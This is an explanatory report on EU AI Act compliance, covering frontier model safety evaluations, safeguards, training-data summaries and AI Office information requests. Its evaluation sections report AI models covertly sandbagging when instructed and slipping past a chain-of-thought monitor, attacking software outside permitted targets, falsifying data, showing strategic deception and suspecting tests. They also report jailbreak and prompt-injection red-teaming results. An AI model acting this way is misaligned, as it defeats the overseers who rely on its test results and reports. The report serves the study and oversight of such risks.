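| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts or reasoning | Cyber, weapons, alignment | Cyber (12 attempts), AI self-improvement | Cyber (10 to 50 attempts), AI research, deceptive behaviour (50 attempts) |
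| Scaffold | Cyber | "Where relevant" | Cyber, AI research, deceptive behaviour |
| Tools | Cyber, weapons | Cyber | Cyber |
| Better prompts | Weapons | "Where relevant" | Weapons, cyber |
| Version without refusals | Weapons | "Where relevant" | None listed |

The institute entered "Not Mentioned" for the other five models: Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The three companies that reported their methods had all signed the whole Code. xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, did not report its methods.

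This compares disclosure between companies and is not evidence of a change over time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro months before the duties applied, so at least one of the three was already using most of these methods. The institute also recorded only whether a document mentions a method, so a company that gave its model ten careless attempts would get the same entry as one that gave it ten good ones. A further weakness is that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 did not specify which tests used a scaffold, special prompts or a version without refusals.

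OpenAI was more specific about Astra, particularly on refusals. Astra refuses many questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer unless testers correct for it. On a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat, Astra answered 63.33% correctly, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning sign. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90.00%.

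The corrected figure is an upper bound, because Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong. But the two figures fall on opposite sides of the warning line, so the choice of method can change whether a result crosses it. Astra crossed the line on two of the other three tests for this threshold with or without the correction, and OpenAI applied its High safeguards. For more advanced biological design, OpenAI also tested a version that does not refuse, which crossed none of OpenAI's provisional warning lines.

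The Gemini 3 Pro report does not mention testing a version of the model without refusals or correcting the scores for refusals. Google partly made up for this by having experts try to extract dangerous information over several stages of an attack, but the published scores on weapons questions could still understate the model's knowledge, and readers cannot tell by how much.

OpenAI's cyber tests came closest to what a well-resourced attacker might do. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a kernel (the core of an operating system), web access and up to 64 helper agents. Experts supervised for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. It broke through the kernel's protections within 12 hours. OpenAI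 used these results against real software, along with its benchmarks, to decide that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

Better elicitation does not help if a model deliberately hides its abilities, which is called sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told the model to avoid detection as well, and had a monitor read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

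OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag covertly, or deliberately underperform without revealing it, and concluded that it probably could not detect this reliably. It did not report Astra sandbagging unprompted in its capability tests. Google checked Gemini 3 Pro's test transcripts for sandbagging and found none, though it found cases where the model recognised that it was in an artificial environment. OpenAI's evidence suggests that a company can use current methods in good faith and still fail to detect sandbagging.

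### Outside evaluators, named and unnamed

Google DeepMind used outside testers in all five risk areas for Gemini 3 Pro but did not name them. Its report refers to them throughout as "third party evaluator(s)", so it is unclear whether each area had more than one. The testers worked with an earlier version that Google considered similar to the final one. The report does not describe how long they had or what they could see.

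Google did publish some unfavourable findings. The outside testers found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances" and was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models. Google's own experts judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at acting unnoticed.

OpenAI named its main evaluators for Astra and reported results from each:

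- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in simulations of difficult cyber tests. Astra attacked software outside the permitted targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions were silent on internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly.
- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested a near-final version for three days, with access to its reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.
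- SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, tested versions with and without safeguards, including one that does not refuse. Astra set a new high on its virology test, with 57.8%.
- Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 tasks that involve attacking real software and hardware. It solved 86, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest.
- Gray Swan, which makes tools for attacking AI systems, hid malicious instructions in material that Astra had to read. With up to 15 attempts in each scenario, the attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0%.

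This practice goes beyond OpenAI's framework, in which the company commits only that it "may" consult outside experts. It is also closer to the Code than Google's practice, as far as the public can see. SecureBio's access to a version without refusals is particularly useful, because an evaluator that can test only the public product mostly measures the safeguards.

The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Apollo had three days. The UK institute said it had limited time and did not complete its tests of how well monitors could follow Astra's behaviour during longer tasks. In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of bad behaviour as substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

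It is also unclear whether all these evaluators meet the Code's standard of independence, which excludes financial dependence on the developer. The card does not identify who paid for the work. A government institute would meet the standard most easily, while a company that regularly sells testing to the same few developers might not, however good its work.

The governments involved are outside the EU. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, a statement written for a European audience, cites the company's collaborations with the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed a standard round of testing with the US government before Astra's release, and that the government asked for no changes. The card's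 sections on outside evaluators do not mention any US government testing, which suggests that companies can do more evaluation than they publish.

### How well the safeguards held up

Google and OpenAI both describe several layers of protection, but only OpenAI published figures on how the newest layers performed. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google reported that internal and external teams continually try to break the safeguards and that it uses their feedback, but it gave no success rates.

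OpenAI tested Astra against a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. On the most severe biological requests, Astra refused 98.2% of the time, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to beat its earlier models. To guard against Astra scoring well simply because it had learned these attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program it had not used in training.

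OpenAI used at least 200,000 GPU-hours on one part of an automated search for weaknesses. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private firms, which had more information about the safeguards than ordinary users have, then looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

SecureBio found that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test of severe biological requests, without the extra filters, 99.8% of the answers were safe. The two tests use different questions, and SecureBio may want a model to refuse requests that OpenAI deliberately allows. Still, a reader could not see this disagreement from OpenAI's internal tests alone. SecureBio also found that Astra answered fewer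 harmless requests than its predecessor, 95.3% compared with 99%.

### Safeguards followed thresholds

Companies began the main wave of safeguards against misuse before the EU duties, as models approached the thresholds in the companies' own frameworks.

| Date | Model | Safeguards | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's level 3 protections against misuse and theft | Weapons threshold in Anthropic's policy |
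| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High safeguards for biology | Biology threshold in OpenAI's framework |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Blocking of dangerous answers, monitoring of use, limits on abusive accounts | Alert threshold for weapons |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Continued safeguards for cyber and weapons | Alert threshold for cyber; precaution for weapons |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Stricter controls inside OpenAI, a new monitor for users' sessions, vetted access to cyber abilities | Critical threshold for cyber |

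Three of the five models in this table, counting Deep Think, came out before the duties applied. The safeguards share a basic design in which the developer trains the model to refuse, adds separate systems that check requests and answers, and acts against accounts that look dangerous.

Astra's safeguards go further in several ways. As the model writes, classifiers check its internal activity for patterns that suggest a harmful answer is coming, and the system can pause the output for another check. OpenAI had already introduced this for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI can also switch Astra to a stricter setting for accounts that look risky, so that it refuses a wider range of requests. Vetted security professionals get fewer refusals for defensive work. In one set of tests, Astra completed 92% of requests for proof-of-concept attacks with this access, compared with 2.4% without it.

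The new monitor is a different sort of protection because it guards against the model's own unauthorised actions as well as malicious users. It reads Astra's reasoning and actions while the model uses tools, and it can pause or end a session. However, it runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and it does not cover one of OpenAI's older interfaces for software developers. OpenAI had built the monitor for internal use and extended it to customers with Astra. It attributed the stricter internal controls to the Critical threshold and to its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

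OpenAI's September 2026 releases were all subject to the same law, but their safeguards varied with the company's assessment of each model's capability. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra and after the Commission had gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI released two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It classed them as High rather than Critical for cyber offence and gave them the same safeguards as the previous generation.

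The Code's rules could still discourage a company from quietly ignoring a threshold when the safeguards become expensive. But the thresholds that triggered these protections came from the companies' own frameworks, and none of the reasons Google and OpenAI give in their documents refers to the EU.

### Why the companies thought the remaining risk acceptable

Google's brief justification for releasing Gemini 3 Pro was that the model had not reached any critical level, which made it acceptable to release under Google DeepMind's own criteria. The company added that its "internal decision making processes" had approved the launch, whereas its earlier Deep Think card named the Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that made release decisions.

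OpenAI's decision to release Astra was harder to justify because the model had reached the highest cyber threshold. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended release based on a confidential report on the safeguards, and its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The card summarizes that report but doesn't estimate how likely severe harm remains with the safeguards in place.

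OpenAI was more open about one weakness, which is that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about what the model is doing than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes there. In one comparison, it followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it harder to catch bad behaviour by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI was still confident in releasing Astra because its tests showed that the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions.

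That argument relies on tests of good behaviour, which are informative only if the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. Apollo found that Astra often did suspect one. To address this, OpenAI replayed 54,218 real tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The difference remained, at about 57%, when OpenAI excluded cases where either model had shown awareness of a test. This is the best evidence in the card for OpenAI's claim, although OpenAI could exclude only cases where a model put its suspicion into words.

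The Code requires signatories to state when their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The closest the public card comes to this is OpenAI's promise not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. The card does not specify the limit.

### Whether a longer card means better testing

The Astra card, including its appendices, has more than 90 figures, compared with six in the Gemini 3 Pro report, but much of the extra length adds little evidence about severe risk. For example, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, even at its lowest reasoning setting, but this score shows very little on its own. OpenAI thinks it may be inflated, because in one task the model failed with the flaw it was given and used another that it remembered. On a new version of the test,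 with flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends, Astra's success rate was 31.5%.

A shorter document can also reflect a better choice of tests. Google dropped a set of 102 cyber tasks that it had used for Deep Think because they added little to its main benchmark. OpenAI is considering dropping two of its four biology tests at the High threshold because they may now be too easy to distinguish between models.

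The best argument for long system cards is that outsiders can check a published method. OpenAI explained that it was retiring a test of protein binding partly because a variable name in the test environment revealed that each question had a single correct answer, which some versions of the model had detected. Anyone who relied on earlier scores from that test now has a reason to doubt them. OpenAI also corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because it had set up the test wrongly, and it revised the section on alignment to stress that an absence of failures does not prove a model reliable. A company that published only its conclusions could have made the same mistakes without outsiders knowing.

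Critics can also use the details, because published metrics give them something specific to dispute. The commentary on Astra's release quotes a reader who asked how OpenAI could measure "alignment" at all, and an OpenAI employee who conceded that the company's metrics do not fully solve the problem.

But outsiders are least able to check results where the stakes are highest. They can rerun a public benchmark, but a model may have seen the answers in training. Companies therefore rely increasingly on private tests, such as OpenAI's biology tests with unpublished laboratory data. Keeping these tests private makes them more trustworthy as measurements, but it also means that only an independent evaluator with enough access and time can really check the results. That is why the fact that Apollo had three days matters more than the number of figures reported.

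The argument also depends on companies continuing to publish. In July 2026, Google DeepMind offered the full results of its evaluations in "safety reports" on its frontier safety web page, but listed only Gemini 3 Pro, which was then eight months old. Google still summarises its safety results in the model cards for newer models. The Code allows signatories to skip a public summary for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, so a missing report could be legitimate. Outsiders would still lack the manipulation results, the number of attempts and the outside findings that made the November report worth checking.

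## Training data summaries before and after enforcement began

The training data summary, unlike the public summary of a Model Report, is compulsory for every general-purpose model, whether or not its developer signed the Code. It is therefore the clearest test of whether the law affects what developers do.

Large developers were not publishing such summaries voluntarily. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *How to train your GPAI model*, described them as increasingly reluctant to disclose their training data even before the duty applied. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) blame the AI race, saying developers were once more open but became secretive to gain an advantage and avoid liability. The required summaries are public and follow a fixed form, so outsiders can count them and check which fields a company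 has filled in.

The summaries are evidence only about documentation. The template has no field for dangerous capabilities, safety tests or the reasons for releasing a model, so a developer could complete it without doing any safety testing. Companies have to describe how they removed illegal content from the training data, but a company that removed virology papers to make its model less dangerous would not have to report it, even though the Code lists filtering training data among its examples of safeguards.

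### What companies have to fill in

The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish these summaries began. More than 430 organisations and people had answered an earlier consultation. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that using the template is mandatory, unlike signing the Code.

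The first part identifies the company and the model, then covers the size, languages and general content of the training data. To report size, a company only has to tick one of three boxes for each type of content. Text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Type of content | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
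| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The middle range for text is so wide that it covers both a model trained on 2 billion tokens and one trained on 9 trillion. Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticized the AI Office for settling for approximate ranges.

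The second part covers where the data came from, and the required detail varies by source:

- **Public datasets:** the name of, and a link to, each dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type.
- **Licensed data:** only whether the company has licences and for which types of content.
- **Other private datasets:** names only if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description.
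- **Data the company collected from the web:** the names and behaviour of its crawlers, the collection period, the kinds of website, and a list of the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **User data:** whether the company trained on it, and which of its products it came from.
- **Synthetic data:** the names of the AI models that generated it, if they are on the market.

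In the third part, the company describes how it respects rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining and how it removes illegal content.

The European Commission presents the uneven detail as a compromise between rightsholders' interests and companies' trade secrets. Companies do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources or the individual works they used. A newspaper could look for its website in the list of domains, but if the site falls outside the top 10%, the Commission only recommends that companies voluntarily answer the newspaper's questions. The AI Office checks whether a company has filled in the template correctly but does not investigate individual works. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, rightsholders who go to court must still prove that a company used their content.

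A company must publish the summary by the day it releases the model, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. One summary can cover several models if its content would be identical for all of them. Counts of summaries, models and providers are therefore different measures.

### From none to 80

On 9 December 2025, four months after the duty to publish training data summaries began, Open Future looked for summaries from three signatories that had released new models: OpenAI (GPT-5), Google (Gemini 3) and Mistral AI (Mistral 3, which had just come out). In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller reported that none had published a meaningful summary. OpenAI's system card covered GPT-5's training data in one sentence, which mentioned the public internet, partners, and data from users and trainers. Google and Mistral AI wrote slightly more.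 OpenAI's and Google's disclosures were largely in line with those for their earlier models, so the duty had made little visible difference.

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin searched more widely in January 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found four summaries from four providers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI or xAI. Microsoft had published a file with a similar structure for its Phi-4 model but had not labelled it as the summary required by the Act. On 24 March 2026, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* repeated the figure of four providers and noted that all their models were small, open-source or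 both. It announced the January research, so the figure may not come from a new search.

The total was far higher by 7 August, five days after enforcement began, when AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI. The Lab thought that about 20 more models needed one. By early December 2026, the Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries from 28 providers and 46 models without one.

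| Date | Who counted | Summaries found | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | Open Future | None from OpenAI, Google or Mistral AI | All three had released new models |
| January 2026 | Blankvoort and colleagues | 4, from 4 providers, plus Microsoft's unlabelled file | None from the six leading developers they checked first |
| 7 August 2026 | AI Accountability Lab | 39 | About 20 models |
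| Early December 2026 | AI Accountability Lab | 80, from 28 providers | 46 models |

Most of the large developers therefore published their first summaries between the spring of 2026 and the first days of enforcement. Some were very late. Google and Mistral AI should have published summaries for Gemini 3 Pro and the Mistral 3 models on the days they released them, in November and December 2025. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, is in neither of the Lab's December lists.

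The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the number of missing ones more than doubled, so summaries fell from 66% to 63% of the combined total. This comparison is rough because the AI Accountability Lab had decided to be stricter about closely related models. When OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, the Lab accepted that one summary might legally cover both if Luna was the base for Sol, but it planned to treat such models as separate in future.

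Microsoft published 20 of the 80 summaries, 11 of them for its Phi family of small models. Several of these models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, date from before August 2025 and do not need a summary until August 2027. Publishing these summaries early helps transparency, but including them in the total overstates how well companies are meeting the current deadline.

The list of missing summaries is probably incomplete. All 46 models on it come from companies that signed the whole Code, most likely because the AI Accountability Lab searched signatories' models more thoroughly. The Lab had found no summaries from Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi or Huawei in August, yet none of their models is on the list.

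Some of the missing summaries are still informative. Anthropic had summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models but not for six earlier ones released after the duty began, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Google had two summaries, and 14 of its models had none. IBM, which scored 95 out of 100 in Wan and colleagues' transparency index, had none for four versions of its Granite models. IBM may well have disclosed most of the information elsewhere, but the law requires it to use the template.

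Companies that did not sign the Code also published summaries. Meta had one for each of three Muse models. In August the Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Between those months, the AI Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 companies without detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

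### How the Lab scores a summary

The Lab gives each summary one grade for transparency and one for usefulness. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness measures whether people can find and understand it well enough to act on it, for example by enforcing their copyright.

Under AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, researchers answer up to 242 questions about the document and its contents. Each answer earns 0 for insufficient information, 0.5 for partially sufficient or 1 for sufficient. The researchers multiply this by a weight from 1 to 25 for the question's importance. They leave out questions that don't apply to a model but count optional fields, to reward companies that go beyond the minimum. The percentage is points earned divided by points available. A+ starts at 95%, A at 90%, B+ at 80%, B at 75%, C+ at 60%, C at 50%, D+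 at 40% and D at 25%.

Hugging Face's summary for its SmolLM3-3B model shows how this works. The section on the document itself has 25 points for usefulness:

- 13 points are for accessibility, including three for keeping all the information in one document and one for letting people export it. SmolLM3 earned 8.5, partly because Hugging Face published the summary as an interactive web page that was hard to save.
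- 12 points are for comprehension, including three for being readable. SmolLM3 earned 6.

That is 14.5 points out of 25, or 58%. Across the whole summary, SmolLM3 earned 144.5 of 168 points for usefulness (86%, a B+). (These point totals are calculated from the published weights and percentages.) Its transparency score was 82.5%, also a B+. It lost marks on synthetic data, where Hugging Face left one field empty and put the information in the next.

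The grades depend heavily on how section scores are combined. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as an average of the section scores, but their published totals match the points method. SmolLM3 got 0% for usefulness on synthetic data, a section that carries few points. If every section counted equally, its overall usefulness score would be about 70%, and its grade would fall from B+ to C+. A one-grade difference between two summaries is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

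There are other reasons for caution. In the first study, one researcher scored each summary and a second checked the scores with them instead of scoring independently. The researchers set the weights using their own judgement and had not tested the framework with rightsholders or regulators. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, funded the study and employs one of its three authors. More importantly, the Lab assumes that the information is correct unless the summary contradicts itself, so a company could get a good grade for a clear and complete account of its data that is false.

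### Later summaries scored lower

The four labelled summaries from January all scored B+ or A for transparency. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus did best, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 file scored 33.3% for transparency (a D) and 24.5% for usefulness (an F). When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

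By August the average had fallen to a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab had graded 64 summaries by December. For transparency, 15 had a B or better, 46 had a C+ or C, and three were below C. Grades for usefulness were lower, with 27 below C. The table gives the December results for some of the best-known developers and the two with the best grades.

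| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, one C+ | D+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | 8 | C+, one D | C to F |
| Mistral AI | 5 | C | C |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| xAI | 2 | C+ and C | C |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ |

Small and open developers published summaries first, and large developers published later and scored lower, so the fall in the average does not show that companies got worse at writing summaries. Small developers that published later still did well. Pleias, a French company, earned the top grade on both measures for one summary, and Aleph Alpha, a German company, earned an A+ for transparency.

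The comparison is fairer for developers that published several summaries. OpenAI got the same two grades for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's grades barely changed across eight summaries. Nvidia improved from C+ to B for transparency, and Microsoft's newer summaries were better than its Phi-4 file. The Swiss AI Initiative fell from an A to a B+, even though its team had discussed the first summary's faults with the researchers and promised to take them into account.

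Small developers could also score well more easily. SmolLM3 and Apertus scored 100% on the section about data collected from the web, but most of its questions did not apply to them. Bria AI reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. A large developer with its own crawler has to describe the crawler and list the domains, which is probably the most sensitive information in the template.

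Large developers mostly left this information out. In August the AI Accountability Lab found no provider that named the specific websites it had crawled. Some, including Mistral AI, did not name their crawlers, so website owners could not tell which ones to block. Many companies said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. Each version covers a different period, so readers could not work out which pages were in the training data.

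The Lab also objected to vague wording. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods for filtering illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it used them for that model. Google wrote a single document for broad families of models, while Anthropic and Mistral AI wrote separate ones, which often showed important differences between models in the same family. The documents were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

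The Lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick" their way out of their obligations. The missing domains are good evidence for this, because the template explicitly requires them. The evidence on intent is weaker, since vague summaries could also result from cautious lawyers or poor records. The Lab's grades are not legal findings, and it describes low-quality summaries only as potentially in breach of the Act.

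### What developers on Hugging Face wrote about the Act

Thousands of smaller AI developers share their work on Hugging Face, the largest platform for distributing AI models. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, November 2026) reported how often the AI Act was mentioned there.

The three researchers, from the University of Passau, collected the public models, datasets and demonstration apps created on the platform up to 2 September 2026, a month after enforcement began. They gathered about 4.2 million cards (the documentation pages of models, datasets and apps), a million discussions, and the descriptions of more than 70 million file changes. They searched these for "AI Act", "AIA", "Artificial Intelligence Act" and the law's official number, and found 3,332 matches. Two of the researchers read and classified each match. More than half were false matches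 or not in English. Many of the false matches came from "AIA", which is also the code for the Arosi language.

They were left with 1,567 real mentions. Only 1,394 cards mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000.

| Type of mention | Cards | Discussions | File changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about compliance or who is responsible for it | 1,129 | 16 | 63 |
| Material that explains or reuses the Act | 137 | 7 | 34 |
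| Tools to help with compliance | 116 | 3 | 35 |
| Claims that the Act doesn't apply | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Alleged violations | 3 | 15 | 0 |

(The figure of 116 is what remains after subtracting the other categories.)

Most claims on the cards were only a sentence or a paragraph long. Some developers declared that their model complied, others told users that compliance was their responsibility, and some classified their own system under the Act's risk categories. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that these statements focus on who is responsible and give little information about how anyone complies. One developer claimed an exemption because it trained its model with fewer than 10^23 operations. That figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and the Act sets no such minimum.

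Users made 15 allegations in discussions, almost as many as the compliance claims, but one person opened ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three cases. One discussion described a change that went beyond documentation. The owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 retired both models, partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act.

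The study is stronger evidence about awareness than about compliance. Many projects on Hugging Face are small or specialised and don't fall under the rules for general-purpose models. A developer could also publish a training data summary without naming the Act on the card, and the search would miss it. Microsoft's Phi-4 file, for example, was in the model's Hugging Face repository without any label linking it to the Act. The study has no earlier count for comparison, so it can't show whether mentions increased when the duties or the fines began. It also covers very little of the work of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose best models can't be downloaded from Hugging Face.

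### Why companies delayed, and what critics answered

Companies gave few public reasons for delay. In January 2026, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral AI did not reply, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. The template was new and caused some confusion. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported doubts about the scope of the list of domains. Confusion is a reasonable excuse for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two weeks after the template came out, but a much weaker one for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out almost four months after the template. Blankvoort and colleagues also point out that small teams had managed to fill it in.

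Critics think the companies were waiting for enforcement. Open Future described a "game of chicken" in which each developer waited for another to publish the first complete summary. The rise from a handful of summaries in the spring to 39 in August fits this explanation, but a California law on training data had also applied since 1 January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" of datasets covering 12 kinds of information, according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*.

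The main argument for keeping summaries short is that detailed ones would reveal trade secrets. Developers regard how they choose, clean and combine data as part of what makes their models better than their competitors'. In the debate over the Californian law, industry groups argued that very detailed disclosure would help rivals copy developers' methods. The Commission partly accepted this argument when it designed the EU template, so companies can use broad size ranges and leave out the mix of sources.

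Open Future responds that there is little left to protect, because all the major developers train on more or less the same material, everything publicly available, and their lists of top domains would therefore look nearly identical. This is plausible but remains a guess until several large developers publish their lists. If Open Future is right, publishing would do the companies little commercial harm.

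The Law Society of Ireland warned that compulsory disclosure may expose companies to legal claims. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly using its users' comments to train Claude. The AI Accountability Lab found that Anthropic's summaries contained no information about the websites it had crawled, and that no company's summary mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. The risk of lawsuits is probably a stronger reason for withholding this information than trade secrets, but it is a poor justification, because the Act requires summaries partly so that rightsholders can enforce their rights.

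The best reason for a missing summary is that models released before the duty began have until 2027 to comply. Companies may also leave gaps in these models' summaries if the information can't be recovered or would take disproportionate effort to recover, as long as they state and justify the gaps. The Lab did not count summaries for these older models as missing in August 2026. The later deadline doesn't apply to the models on the Lab's December list that came out after 2 August 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's video generator Sora 2.

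## Information requests and safety incidents since August 2026

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI published a statement for European readers on how it had strengthened its approach to safety "in line with the EU framework". Most of the dozen or so practices it lists are older than the EU duties.

### How old OpenAI's listed practices are

In the statement, OpenAI gives dates only for its Preparedness Framework and a European cybersecurity plan. The table adds the year each of the others began.

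| Practice | Began | Before the EU duties? |
|---|---|---|
| System cards with major releases | 2023 or earlier | Yes |
| Preparedness Framework | 2023, revised in April 2025 | Yes |
| Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts who test models | 2023 | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum, the industry group | 2023 | Yes |
| Model Spec, a public description of how models should behave | 2024 | Yes |
| Work with American and British government testers | 2024 | Yes |
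| Content Credentials, metadata on where an image came from | 2024 | Yes |
| Support for the Code | July 2025 | Yes, by three weeks |
| Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security staff fewer refusals | Early 2026 | No |
| EU Cyber Action Plan | May 2026 | No |
| Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | No |

Only three of the eleven began after August 2025, and of those, OpenAI wrote only the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal duties like those in Article 55. OpenAI says it runs the cyber programme because the same abilities help defenders and attackers, a problem it would have faced without any EU law. Under the EU Cyber Action Plan, OpenAI gives European agencies and operators of critical infrastructure access to its strongest cyber models. The plan is new and specific to Europe, but the AI Act doesn't require it, and the plan widens access to models instead of adding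 a test.

The dates do not show how much each practice has changed. OpenAI's 2023 documents and its document for GPT-6 Astra are all called system cards, but the newer one includes results from five named outside evaluators. A company that tested more thoroughly under an old heading would look unchanged in this table. But OpenAI gives no example in the statement of a test or safeguard that it added because of the Act. It also omits its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, which it had disclosed ten days earlier.

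### The first information requests

Soon after gaining its new powers, the AI Office opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the Office, and Verdict reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, became its lead scientific adviser. The Office then sent its first formal information requests.

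Sources disagree on when the Commission first used its new powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, gives 24 August, and Mondaq gives 29 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, rules out the later date. In an interview for the article, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week, which began on Monday 24 August.

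One set of requests concerned safety, and went to developers of the most advanced models. According to Virkkunen, the AI Office wanted to know:

- how the companies protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI system can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor use of a model after release.

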